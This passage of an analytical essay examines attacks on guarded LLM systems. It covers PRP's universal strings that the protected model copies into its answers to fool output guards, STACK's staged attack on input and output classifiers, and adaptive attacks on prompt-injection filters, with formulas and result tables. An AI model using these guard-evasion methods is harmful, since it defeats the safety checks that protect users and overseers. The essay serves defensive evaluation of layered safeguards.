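The equation also assumes that the rest of the answer stays the same, which is unlikely. The prefix adds a lot of text to the prompt, and the model writes its answer after a line of gibberish. Either change could make the answer worse or turn it into a refusal. But the changes can also help the attack. In some of Mangaokar and colleagues' tests, PRP succeeded more often against a guarded model than the original jailbreak did with no guard. Citing earlier work, they attribute this to the examples in the prefix, which seem to make the model more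 willing to answer harmful requests.

The second equation requires a string that works on every answer, but a real string works on most answers. If the protected model picks its words with some randomness, the same prompt may produce $D$ on one attempt and not on the next.

An attack can succeed even if the equations do not hold. The attacker only needs the model to produce a harmful, useful answer that the guard labels safe, often enough to justify the effort.

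### How long the string should be

The length of $D$ involves a tradeoff between the two stages. A longer string gives the search more tokens to adjust and adds more text that can mislead the guard, but it also gives the protected model more chances to make a copying mistake.

Mangaokar and colleagues tested how a string's length affects how often the model copies it and how often it fools the guard, using lengths of 5, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 80 tokens. To measure copying, they drew 100 random strings of each length and checked how often Mistral-7B, a small open model, reproduced them in its answers to 10 harmful requests. To measure the effect on the guard, they computed a universal string of each length against Vicuna-33B and placed it by hand in front of Mistral-7B's answers to 100 harmful requests. Longer strings generally fooled the guard more often but were copied less reliably. Lengths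 of about 15 to 20 tokens gave the best balance.

This range comes from one protected model and one guard, so it may not hold for others. The copying test used random strings, whereas the guard test used optimised ones, which may be easier or harder to copy than random strings of the same length. Mistral-7B complied with nearly all harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so the test doesn't show how a long string affects a model that tends to refuse.

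### A worked example

The approximate version of the proof is a formula with four probabilities. Let $c$ be the chance that the protected model complies with the request, and $q$ the chance that it copies $D$ correctly. Let $u$ be the guard's miss rate on harmful answers that begin with $D$, and $m$ its miss rate on harmful answers without it. Then

$$\text{success} = c\,[\,qu + (1 - q)\,m\,].$$

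With the invented values $c = 0.9$, $q = 0.9$, $u = 0.95$ and $m = 0.15$, the protected model complies in 900 of 1,000 attempts. It copies the string correctly in 810 of those answers, and the guard misses about 770 of them. The other 90 harmful answers lack a correct copy, and the guard misses 13 or 14 of them. In total, about 783 attempts succeed, or 78%. Without the string, the guard would miss 15% of the 900 harmful answers, so the attacker would succeed in 13.5% of attempts.

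One can rewrite the formula as

$$\text{success} = c\,[\,m + q\,(u - m)\,],$$

which separates what the jailbreak achieves alone from what the string adds. With these numbers, the string adds 64.8 percentage points.

Lowering $q$ or $u$ helps the defender much more than lowering $m$. Suppose the defender retrains the guard until it catches every harmful answer that does not contain the string, so that $m$ falls from 0.15 to 0 while $u$ stays the same. The guard now looks perfect on an ordinary test, but the attack still succeeds 77% of the time. If the defender instead makes copying fail nine times out of ten, so that $q$ falls to 0.1, the success rate drops to about 21%, even with the original guard. Lowering $u$ to 0.3 instead reduces it to about 26%.

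The formula multiplies these probabilities as if they were independent, but they may not be. A model that follows the pattern in the prefix may also be more likely to comply, in which case the share of harmful answers with correct copies is higher than $q$. The prefix may also change $c$ itself, and then comparing 78% with 13.5% mixes the effect of the string with the effect of the examples. An experimenter who measures $u$ by placing $D$ in front of existing answers also has to assume that the guard reacts the same way to answers the model wrote after $D$.

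The formula also treats a faulty copy as no copy. A string with one wrong token may still mislead the guard somewhat, which would make the real success rate higher than the formula predicts. Stray gibberish may also make some guards more likely to block an answer, which would make the real rate lower. One can remove all these assumptions by measuring each probability under the conditions in which it applies, such as the guard's miss rate on answers that the protected model wrote with a faulty copy. However, it is simpler to run the whole attack and count the successes than to take all these measurements.

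The formula still helps show how the best length depends on the protected model. Suppose the model copies each token correctly with probability $a$, independently of the others, so that it copies a whole string of $n$ tokens correctly with probability $q = a^n$. The table uses invented values for $u$ and keeps $c = 0.9$ and $m = 0.15$.

| Length of the string | Guard's miss rate with the string ($u$) | Success if $a = 0.99$ | Success if $a = 0.999$ |
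|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 40% | 35% | 36% |
| 20 tokens | 90% | 69% | 80% |
| 80 tokens | 98% | 47% | 82% |

With the less accurate copier, 20 tokens is clearly the best of these lengths because the longest string is copied intact less than half the time, but the longest string does slightly better when the copier is more accurate. So if newer protected models copy unrequested text as reliably as requested text, the best length today may well be above the 15 to 20 tokens that Mangaokar and colleagues found.

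## What the 2024 experiments measured

Mangaokar and colleagues tested PRP by running the whole attack against guarded systems and counting how many harmful requests got an answer. They used models available in February 2024. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the results don't estimate the risk to a current product.

### How the tests worked

Most tests used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. The tests with PAP used the requests from PAP's paper. Almost all the PAP results are even percentages, which suggests a set of 50 requests, although one result of 33% doesn't fit.

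Three of the protected models, Llama 2 70B, Vicuna 33B and Guanaco 13B, had safety training, so the attacker needed a jailbreak to get harmful answers from them. The other three, Mistral 7B and two "uncensored" versions of the open model WizardLM, answer many harmful requests without one. Mangaokar and colleagues included them to simulate an attacker with a perfect jailbreak.

The guards were Llama 2 70B, Vicuna 33B, Llama Guard, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. Llama Guard used a version of its own template, and the others used the yes-or-no question from Phute and colleagues.

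GCG normally needs the protected model's gradients, which this attacker doesn't have, so the team computed GCG suffixes on three smaller open models and relied on them transferring to the protected model. PAP needs no gradients, because a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 does the rewriting. Finding a universal string took little compute, at most 70 minutes on four A100 GPUs for the largest guard.

### Safety-trained models

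The table gives attack success rates for some of the tests in which the attacker had the guard's weights (white-box) or could query it (black-box).

| Protected model | Jailbreak | Guard | No guard | Guard, jailbreak alone | Guard, PRP white-box | Guard, PRP black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 33B | GCG | Llama 2 70B | 90% | 16% | 80% | 79% |
| Vicuna 33B | GCG | Vicuna 33B | 90% | 14% | 61% | 73% |
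| Vicuna 33B | PAP | Llama 2 70B | 88% | 64% | 92% | 86% |
| Guanaco 13B | GCG | Llama 2 70B | 88% | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Guanaco 13B | PAP | Vicuna 33B | 84% | 33% | 70% | 74% |
| Llama 2 70B | GCG | Llama 2 70B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | PAP | Llama 2 70B | 66% | 56% | 74% | 74% |

For Vicuna 33B under GCG, the Llama 2 guard cut the success rate from 90% to 16%, and PRP brought it back to 80%. With 100 requests, a measured rate of 16% is consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 24%, and a measured rate of 80% with about 71% to 87%. Chance can't explain this gap, though it could explain many of the smaller differences in the table.

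The GCG suffixes never worked on Llama 2 70B, even without a guard, so PRP had almost no harmful answers to get past the guard and its success rate stayed at 1% to 2%. PAP worked on this model, but the guard already missed most of the resulting answers, so the universal string could raise the success rate less.

In other tests the attacker had no access to the guard and used strings fitted to four small Vicuna and Guanaco models. Each cell below gives the success rate of PAP alone, then with PRP.

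| Guard | Protecting Llama 2 70B | Protecting Vicuna 33B | Protecting Guanaco 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PAP alone) | 66% | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% → 80% | 12% → 88% | 4% → 84% |
| Gemini Pro | 50% → 74% | 56% → 80% | 46% → 78% |
| Llama 2 70B | 56% → 78% | 64% → 80% | 50% → 76% |

GPT-3.5 was by far the best of these guards against PAP alone, but the worst once the attacker added PRP strings transferred from other models. A developer who chose a guard by its results on ordinary jailbreaks would therefore have picked the one most vulnerable to these strings. They may have worked well on GPT-3.5 partly because two of the four models used to find them were Vicunas, which were trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

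### Models that need no jailbreak

PAP's answers often look like responsible advice, which makes it hard to tell how much the string contributes to an attack's success. The models without safety training give a cleaner test, because they answer openly and the guards catch most of what they write. In the next table, each cell gives the rate for the plain request and then the rate with PRP. The attacker had white-box access to the first three guards and no access to the last two.

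| Protected model | No guard | Llama 2 70B | Vicuna 33B | Llama Guard | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 8% → 98% | 12% → 89% | 48% → 91% | 13% → 80% | 4% → 59% |
| WizardLM 7B | 57% | 9% → 83% | 10% → 77% | 27% → 82% | 8% → 80% | 9% → 66% |
| WizardLM Falcon 7B | 79% | 17% → 97% | 16% → 85% | 42% → 91% | 19% → 85% | 13% → 67% |

The rise from 8% to 98% for Mistral 7B is probably the strongest evidence that both stages of PRP work. In the formula from the previous section,

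$$\text{success} = c\,[\,qu + (1 - q)\,m\,],$$

the guard's ordinary miss rate $m$ is about 0.08 here. Even if Mistral complied every time ($c = 1$), the result can reach 0.98 only if $q$ and $u$ are both at least about 0.98. So either Mistral copied the string almost perfectly, or imperfect copies fooled the guard as well.

The attack also worked without access to the guard's weights, though less often. Against the Llama 2 guard, strings fitted to that guard succeeded on 98%, 83% and 97% of requests for the three models. Strings fitted to other models succeeded on 66%, 61% and 53%.

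Llama Guard, the only one of the five trained specifically for moderation, let through the most answers before any attack. This may be partly because the team showed it only the answer, while Inan and colleagues designed its template to contain a conversation.

An appendix reports tests on a different kind of guard, built on RoBERTa, an older language model that reads a whole text and outputs a label instead of writing a reply. With Vicuna 33B as the protected model, PRP raised PAP's success rate from 22% of requests to 90% with white-box access and 92% with black-box access. GCG's rate rose from 13% to 58% and 61%, respectively, so the weakness isn't limited to guards that generate their verdict as a word.

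### Claims that go further than the tables

Mangaokar and colleagues write that PRP "recovers or exceeds" the original jailbreak's success rate without a guard "in all cases", and infer that the guard adds little safety. In their results for safety-trained models, PRP matches or exceeds the unguarded rate in 18 of 33 comparisons and falls short in the other 15. Four of the 18 are the tests of GCG on Llama 2 70B, where the unguarded rate was 0%, so PRP could not fall short.

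Eight of the 15 shortfalls are under ten percentage points and could be noise, but the larger ones are harder to dismiss as noise. Vicuna 33B answered 90% of requests under GCG without a guard, but only 61% to 80% under PRP with one, across the two guards and two levels of access. At 61%, the guarded system stopped about a third of the attacks that would have worked on the model alone.

The claim is defensible if "recovers" means only that PRP restores much of the lost success. In every test, adding PRP to the same requests or jailbreaks raised their success rate against the same guard, sometimes by over 80 points.

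On average, a random search with black-box access found strings that worked about as well as those found with gradients. Over the 12 pairs of results with safety-trained models, the white-box attack succeeded 67% of the time and the black-box attack 66%. This is the basis for another claim, that gradients add little, but the comparison was uneven. For every guard except Llama Guard, the black-box search compared twice as many candidates at each step. Against Llama Guard, where both attacks compared the same number, the black-box attack did slightly better on two protected models and slightly worse on the third.

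The averages also don't show that the better attack depended on the guard. The black-box attack did better in eight of nine tests against the Vicuna guard, while the white-box attack did better in seven of nine against the Llama 2 guard. The team presumably computed one string for each guard and level of access, then reused it across protected models and jailbreaks. In that case, the nine tests of a guard mostly compare the same two strings, and a string that happened to work well could decide most of the results. Using several strings per guard would have made the comparison fairer.

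The best-known result also changed between versions of the paper. In their preprint of February 2024, Mangaokar and colleagues reported success rates of 59% and 55% for PRP with GCG on Vicuna 33B and the Llama 2 guard. The version published that August has 80% and 79%, while the other figures in the table stayed the same. Mangaokar and colleagues do not explain the change. One possible reason is that the propagation prefix changed. Its example exchanges all came from harmless requests in the preprint, but from either AdvBench or a harmless set in the published version.

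### Why PRP sometimes beats the unguarded rate

WizardLM 7B answered 57% of harmful requests without a guard and up to 91% with one under PRP. A guard can only block answers, so it can't explain the increase. Mangaokar and colleagues, citing earlier work, attribute such gains to the examples in the prefix.

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) put examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before a new harmful request. Ten examples raised the attack's success rate on AdvBench from 1% to 87% for Vicuna 7B and from 0% to 58% for Llama 2 7B. For GPT-4, the success rate was 1% with five examples, 46% with ten and 81% with twenty.

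Wei and colleagues explain this by treating a language model as a mixture of a harmful way of answering, with a small weight $\lambda$, and a safe one with weight $1 - \lambda$. Suppose each harmful example is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times more probable under the harmful way of answering. After $k$ examples, the odds that the model continues in the harmful way are then at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{1 - \lambda}\, e^{k\Delta}.$$

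With $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\Delta = 1$, the bound is about 1 to 370 after one example and about 22 to 1 after ten. The bound grows exponentially, so a model ten times less inclined to harm needs only two or three more examples to reach the same bound. The sudden rise in GPT-4's success rate looks much like this, although a real model isn't a mixture of two fixed ways of answering.

By the same argument, harmless examples should not change the odds, because the harmful and the safe way of answering would presumably produce the same text when an example explains, say, how to renew a library card. But the preprint used only harmless examples and already had the results where PRP beat the unguarded rate. Those figures did not change in the published version, so harmless examples were probably enough to produce them.

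GCG's failure on Llama 2 70B supports the same conclusion. If ten harmful examples can get Llama 2 7B to answer 58% of requests, a prefix full of such examples should have gotten the larger model to answer more than 1% to 2%, unless its size made it much more resistant.

Another explanation is that the string replaces the usual opening of a refusal. A model that has already written something other than "I'm sorry" may be less likely to refuse. Some of the smaller gains could also be chance. For Llama 2 70B under PAP, the difference between 66% and 74% is four requests if the set had 50.

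The tests can't separate these explanations because Mangaokar and colleagues never ran the PRP prompt on a protected model without a guard. That control would have shown how much the prefix alone changes compliance. McKenzie and colleagues did run this control for their own attack, STACK, which tells the model to repeat a string instead of giving it examples that contain the string. Without a guard, the protected model gave fewer harmful answers under STACK than under PAP alone, apparently because the added strings interfered with the request and made the answers less helpful or relevant.

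### What counted as a success

Mangaokar and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. This check takes little compute, and a universal string can't fool it the way it might fool another language model. But an answer without these phrases can still be useless or off-topic, which is a particular risk when the model has just written a line of gibberish. Harmful answers can also be counted as refusals. The list includes "I apologize", so a phishing email that says "I apologize for the inconvenience" would count as one.

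Two authors read all the answers from 100 attacks in one setting, with Vicuna 33B as the protected model and Llama 2 70B as the guard. One agreed with the phrase check on 90% of answers and the other on 89%, and they agreed with each other on 97%. The agreement with the phrase check is less impressive than it sounds, because a check and a reader that each labelled 80 of 100 answers as successes at random would still agree on about 68. The paper also doesn't report which way the disagreements went. If the check found 80 successes and disagreed with a reader on 10 answers, the reader's count could be anywhere from 70 to 90.

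Phrase checks have done much worse elsewhere. *JailbreakBench* (2024) found that one agreed with the majority of three experts on only 56% of 300 examples. The set was hard for a phrase check because 100 of the examples were harmless exchanges, where a good answer contains no refusal. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), which used answers to AdvBench requests, agreement was 62%, and the check counted 53.2% of the harmless answers as successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeatedly sending the same unchanged requests produced a success rate of 100% when measured by refusal phrases but 50% when a language model judged the answers.

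One can't use these error rates to correct PRP's results, because the two studies' phrase lists and answers are too different. The check in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* also missed 13.2% of harmful answers, so it could never produce a success rate above 86.8%, but PRP's reported rates go up to 99%.

PRP's tables suggest that the check counted some harmless answers as successes. Without any jailbreak, Vicuna 33B had a success rate of 17%, and the Llama 2 guard lowered it only to 11%. If all those answers were harmful, the guard missed about 65% of them, compared with only about 18% under GCG. It seems more likely that many of the 17 answers were harmless but contained no refusal phrase, and that the guard was right to pass them. This error makes the guard's performance before PRP was applied look worse than it was, so the string's real effect could be larger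 than the tables suggest.

Asking a language model to judge the answers helps but doesn't solve the problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several of these judges with human labels. On one dataset, the best judge wrongly counted 5.8% of unsuccessful attacks as successes. On a harder dataset without refusals, about a third of the successes that JailbreakBench's judge reported were false.

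*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises studies whose "harmful" requests include some that a model could answer without doing anything wrong, since a high success rate on these shows little. It argues that success rates are comparable only if the requests and the definitions of success are also comparable. PRP's results for GCG shouldn't be compared with its results for PAP, because they come from different sets of requests. Comparisons between results for the same jailbreak are safer.

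### Missing tests and later evidence

Mangaokar and colleagues did not measure how often their guards blocked harmless answers. Their template puts its question before the answer. Phute and colleagues had found that, with this order, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 blocked over 40% of its own harmless answers. If the 70-billion-parameter version had a similar problem, a usable guard would have stopped fewer ordinary jailbreaks, and PRP would have beaten a stricter guard than most developers would accept. McKenzie and colleagues dealt with this by setting every guarded system to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most uses.

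None of the tests included an input classifier, which might have flagged the long and strange prompt before it reached the protected model. The results also do not show how much an attacker would gain from repeated attempts.

No independent team appears to have published a replication of PRP. *SoK* (2025), a large comparison of guards under attack, tested GCG and several newer jailbreaks but not PRP. The closest independent test is McKenzie and colleagues' work on STACK, which also gets the protected model to repeat a string that fools the output guard. They used newer models, protecting Qwen3-14B with guards built on Gemma 2 that screened both requests and answers. STACK succeeded on 71% of requests when the attacker could tell which stage had blocked an attempt, and on 33% when the attacker had to rely on strings fitted to other guards.

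These figures are not directly comparable with PRP's. McKenzie and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 40 attempts worked, which raises the rate, but they accepted only answers that a language model judge gave the highest score, which lowers it. They removed the string from each answer before scoring so that it couldn't fool the judge.

McKenzie and colleagues' results support the idea of passing a string through the protected model, but they cast some doubt on PRP's results for attackers with no access to the guard. Mangaokar and colleagues placed all their transferred strings at the start of the answer, but McKenzie and colleagues could not get a string in that position to transfer effectively. Their target guard used a different base model from the one they practised on, and its prompt was longer and contained examples. Either of these differences, or the newer models, might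 explain the failure, but nobody has tested PRP's original strings against such a guard.

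## Why adding a guard did not multiply the protection

To calculate the combined failure rate, a developer must multiply the protected model's failure rate by the guard's miss rate on the answers the model writes when it fails. This requires a single miss rate, but the PRP experiments produced two very different ones for the same guard.

When Mangaokar and colleagues attacked Vicuna 33B with GCG alone, the model gave in to 90 of 100 requests, and the Llama 2 guard let 16 of the answers through. The guard's miss rate, given that the model had failed, was therefore 16/90, or about 18%. With PRP added, 80 answers got through, and the same division gives 80/90, or about 89%:

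$$0.90 \times 0.18 \approx 0.16 \qquad\qquad 0.90 \times 0.89 \approx 0.80.$$

The first factor, the model's failure rate, is the same in both products. The guard cut the attacker's successes by a factor of 5.6 before PRP and by a factor of 1.1 after it.

These ratios are approximate, because 90 is the number of requests that Vicuna answered under plain GCG, and PRP's prefix can change how often a model complies. The second ratio, the share of harmful answers that the guard missed, must still lie between 80% and 100% by the refusal-phrase check, because under PRP Vicuna answered at least the 80 requests that got through and at most all 100. In other rows of the results, the same division gives an impossible figure. With PAP instead of GCG, PRP succeeded on 92% of requests, but the unguarded model had answered only 88%, which would mean that the guard missed 105% of the harmful answers.

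### Where the guard gets its input

Suppose a bank clerk fills in a form for every loan, and a supervisor approves or rejects the loan after reading only the form. A fraudster who wins over the clerk can also have the clerk write whatever reassures the supervisor. This can work even if the supervisor is more careful and has completely different weaknesses, because the clerk controls what the supervisor sees.

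The guard never sees the disguise that fooled the protected model, which was the argument for treating their failures as independent. But a model that follows an attacker's prompt can also write new text aimed at the guard. In the success formula for PRP, the guard's conditional miss rate is $qu + (1-q)m$. This equals $m$ without the attacker's string and is close to $u$ when the model copies the string reliably. The attacker chose the string to make $u$ as large as possible.

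This differs from what reliability engineers call a common-cause failure, where one event disables several safeguards at once, as when a flood stops both a pump and its backup. Engineers can often protect against a common cause by making the backup different from the original, but this may not help against PRP. When Vicuna 33B guarded another copy of itself, PRP with GCG succeeded on 61% of requests with white-box access and 73% with black-box access. When the larger Llama 2 guarded Vicuna, the rates were 80% and 79%. The comparison probably rests on one string per guard and level of access, so it can't show that using the same model twice is better, but using a different model clearly didn't stop the attack.

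### Layers that fail together without such an attack

Safeguards can also miss the same things when no attacker passes a string through one to reach another. Suppose two layers judge the same input and have miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance that both miss as

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses and $s_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$ measures how much layer $i$'s result varies from one input to the next. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% when $\rho = 0$, 5.5% when $\rho = 0.5$, and 10% when $\rho = 1$. Only in the last case is the second layer useless. At any lower correlation it still catches some of what the first layer misses, just less than the multiplication promises.

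*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured such overlap for safeguards that check the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. The test set contained 560 actions that a safeguard should block, none of them adapted to evade the safeguards. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their misses were independent, both judges would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

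A judge combined with a layer of fixed text-matching rules did much better. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions on their own, so independence would predict a joint miss rate of 1.4%, and the measured rate was 1.3%. Yang turns such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. Two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, depending on the pair and on whether a referral to a human counted as a miss. The rules and one judge were worth between 1.8 and 2.1.

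Some actions are harder than others for any judge to recognise, so misses overlap even between judges that have nothing in common. Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap comes from this difficulty range from 32% to 62%, so the data don't establish whether language models also share blind spots.

A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to its value in a stack. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals as misses, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A developer comparing guards on an ordinary benchmark would have seen an improvement but got no extra protection from it in the stack.

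The rules and judges would probably not remain nearly independent under attack. Yang points out that someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions in a part of the test set they had not been written for.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers who knew the defenses. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, including a guard model, and tailored attacks to each one. They then checked whether the same harmful requests got past different safeguards. The misses were correlated, but running one attack twice on the unprotected model also produced correlated results, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that level by more than the measurement error. The data therefore support neither independence nor a weakness specific to any pair.

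The guard model was the only safeguard that greatly reduced the main attack's success rate, from 74% to 3%. A different attack, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded against the same guard 19% of the time. The 3% miss rate is therefore specific to that guard and that attack, and a developer who multiplies it by other safeguards' miss rates assumes that attackers won't change methods.

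Their results also complicate the claim that extra layers cause few false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the stack to refuse 60% of harmless requests, based on the safeguards' separate rates, but it refused 83%. Both rates are far higher than a real service would accept, partly because the harmless test requests resemble harmful ones. Several of the safeguards had thresholds that blocked only 1% of a different collection of harmless text. Adding such small percentages gives a valid upper limit on false alarms only for the traffic on which they were measured. A layer that rewrites the prompt can also change the next layer's input.

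### When search costs add and when they multiply

A developer might also hope that a second layer makes an attack much harder to find. Whether it does depends on what the attacker can learn from a failed attempt.

A lock with two dials of 1,000 positions each has a million combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, a burglar can solve one dial and then the other, in at most 2,000 tries. Without the clicks, he may need to try all million combinations.

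Now suppose that one in 1,000 random candidates gets past the first layer of a guarded system, and one in 1,000 gets past the second. An attacker who can test the layers separately needs about

$$1{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 2{,}000$$

trials on average. One who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

If the first attacker splits 2,000 trials equally between the layers, it has a 40% chance of solving both. The second attacker has a 0.2% chance with the same number of trials. A third layer of the same kind raises the average number of trials needed to 3,000 for the first attacker and a billion for the second.

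The calculation assumes that the attacker guesses blindly and that a solution for one layer does not spoil the solution for another. Real attackers usually search less blindly, and their solutions sometimes interfere. For instance, a string can distract the protected model from the request. So the numbers show how the attacker's effort grows in each case and shouldn't be read as estimates for a real system.

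PRP needs fewer attempts because the attacker can prepare its parts separately. Suppose he brings ten candidates for each of the two layers, all prepared on other models. Even if the system reveals only the final outcome, he has 100 combinations to try instead of a million. Transfer can therefore defeat such a system, provided that at least one candidate for each layer works.

McKenzie and colleagues sort attackers by how well they can separate the layers. With separable access, the attacker can run each component alone. With semi-separable access, he can use only the whole system but can tell which component blocked him. With inseparable access, he sees only the final outcome. The semi-separable case matters most in practice, because the system appears to hide its components but the attacker can learn from every refusal how far he got. GPT-5's refusals did not identify the component responsible,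 but the researchers found that an attacker could infer it from indirect signs over several queries.

### A staged attack on a system with two guards

PRP was tested only against output guards, so an input classifier might have stopped it. McKenzie and colleagues from the research organisation FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built STACK to test a system that screens both requests and answers.

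The protected model was Qwen3-14B. Both guards used Gemma 2, a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters, with instructions and a few examples but no further training. This setup resisted existing attacks better than ShieldGemma, a moderation model that Google had made from the same base model. The thresholds favoured the defender because they let the system refuse 15% of harmless requests. The harmful requests came from ClearHarm, a set of requests about weapons designed so that a model can comply only by giving dangerous information.

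| Attack | What the attacker could learn from the target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PAP, an existing jailbreak | Not designed for a system with guards | 0% |
| STACK, developed on the target | Which layer blocked each attempt | 71% |
| STACK, transferred from a substitute system | Only whether the whole attempt worked | 33% |

A developer who had tested the system only with PAP would have concluded that its guards caught everything. But an attack designed for layered defenses succeeded on most requests against the same system with the same thresholds.

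The 71% comes from the best of four final versions of the attack. Reporting the best is reasonable because a real attacker would also choose it, but the figure is a poor guide to how a typical version performs. The guards still provided some protection, since even the best version succeeded less often against the guarded system than PAP did against Qwen3-14B with no guards.

The gap between 71% and 33% suggests that concealing the layers helps, but not by how much, because the transferred attack also came from a different search on different guards and used far less computing. McKenzie and colleagues put the computing cost at around $1,000 for the attack developed on the target and $30 for the transferred one, not counting their own trial and error. If the layers had multiplied the cost of the search, both figures would be higher.

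The test system was also smaller and simpler than a commercial one. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) list this among the limits of their work in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, along with testing only English requests about weapons. They add that knowing which layer had refused was "critical" to STACK's effectiveness. They also report finding weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately, which suggests that the approach carries over to larger systems, but the 71% and 33% figures come only from the test system.

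Their recommendations follow from the search costs:

- **Conceal which layer refused.** All refusals should look alike. For example, the protected model can write the refusal even when a guard made the decision.
- **Equalise the timing.** A quick refusal suggests that an early layer stopped the request. The system can hide this by running every stage even after one of them has flagged the conversation.
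- **Restrict access to the guards and their close relatives.** A developer should not publish a production guard, or a near copy of it, as an open model or a moderation service. Training the guard on private data, or starting from an unpublished base model, should also make transfer harder.

Concealment and equal timing are meant to deny an attacker the easy search on the live system. Restricting access is meant to stop him from practising elsewhere, which the other two measures don't prevent. Running every stage to equalize timing uses computing on requests that the system has already decided to refuse. Restricting access rules out an unmodified Llama Guard, which is convenient but which any attacker can also download.

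Relying on concealment alone would be risky. Attackers have often recovered secrets, including encryption keys, from the time a computer takes to respond. McKenzie and colleagues cite this history as a reason to doubt that developers can fully hide the layers.

### Evidence from other combined defenses

Researchers had found the same pattern earlier in image classifiers. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak defenses combine into a strong one. The researchers attacked three combinations, knowing how each worked, and measured the distortion, or how much they had to change an image to fool the whole system.

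One combination ran three manipulated-image detectors, each designed by a different team, and raised an alarm if any of them did. Fooling the classifier alone took an average distortion of 0.11. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, which is about 60% more but still invisible to a person.

To find out why the detectors added so little protection, the team made images to fool one detector at a time and checked whether the same images also fooled the others. The results directly measure the chance that one layer fails given that another has failed.

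| Detector the attack targeted | Also fooled Gong's | Also fooled Metzen's | Also fooled Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's | | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's | 51% | | 92% |
| Feinman's | 21% | 18% | |

Adding Feinman's detector to either of the others would have stopped almost none of the attacks aimed at that other detector. Adding one of the others to Feinman's would have helped much more, since attacks on Feinman's detector fooled each of them only about a fifth of the time. But the combination still would not have been safe, because when the team optimised images against all three detectors at once, it found images that fooled them all with only slightly more distortion. The table therefore explains part of the result, but low transfer between layers does not rule out an input that defeats every layer.

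The designers of the other two combinations meant their parts to complement each other. The first compared the classifier's output on the original image with its outputs on simplified versions. Defeating it took 23% more distortion than defeating its strongest part alone on images of handwritten digits, but less on colour photographs. The second combined a general classifier with specialists for easily confused classes, and it raised the required distortion by 81%. He and colleagues still defeated both combinations on every image they tried.

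Their attacks had an advantage over attacks on a guarded chatbot, because every detector received the same image and the search could usually use gradients from the whole system. Against a guarded chatbot, an attacker has to prepare the parts of the attack separately, as PRP and STACK do.

More recent tests suggest that the individual layers are also weaker than developers report. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of the 12 defenses had success rates near zero. With attacks adapted to each defense and plenty of computing power, the team achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

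Four of the 12 defenses were filters that classify text as safe or unsafe, the group closest to guard models. An automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Another defense, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden task to see whether it still takes the same actions. The search beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how it worked and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge, so secrecy helped somewhat but didn't stop most attacks.

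Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 human attackers. Together, the participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of cases, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A case counted as a success if any participant's attempt worked, so the human figure doesn't measure how often a typical person succeeds.

These tests provide less evidence about combined guards than about single ones. Nasr and colleagues evaluated each of the 12 defenses in isolation. They state that combining several guards did not stop their attacks, but their main results do not give rates for combinations.

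Yet even perfect independence would help little if every layer were this weak. Dung and Mai assumed layers that each fail 10% of the time, so that ten of them leave a negligible risk. If adaptive attacks make each layer fail 90% of the time, two independent layers still let through

$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%,$$

and ten let through 35%. A developer would need 44 such layers to get below 1%, and their combined false alarms would probably make the service unusable long before that. Stacking mediocre safeguards works only if they remain mediocre when someone attacks them.

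### How much a guard is still worth

The pessimistic reading of this evidence is that extra layers add little protection against attackers who adapt to them. PRP raised the guard's conditional miss rate to at least 80%, and STACK took a system with two guards from no failures to failing on most requests. On this view, a guard mainly protects against people who haven't yet learned to beat it, and testing with older attacks gives developers false confidence.

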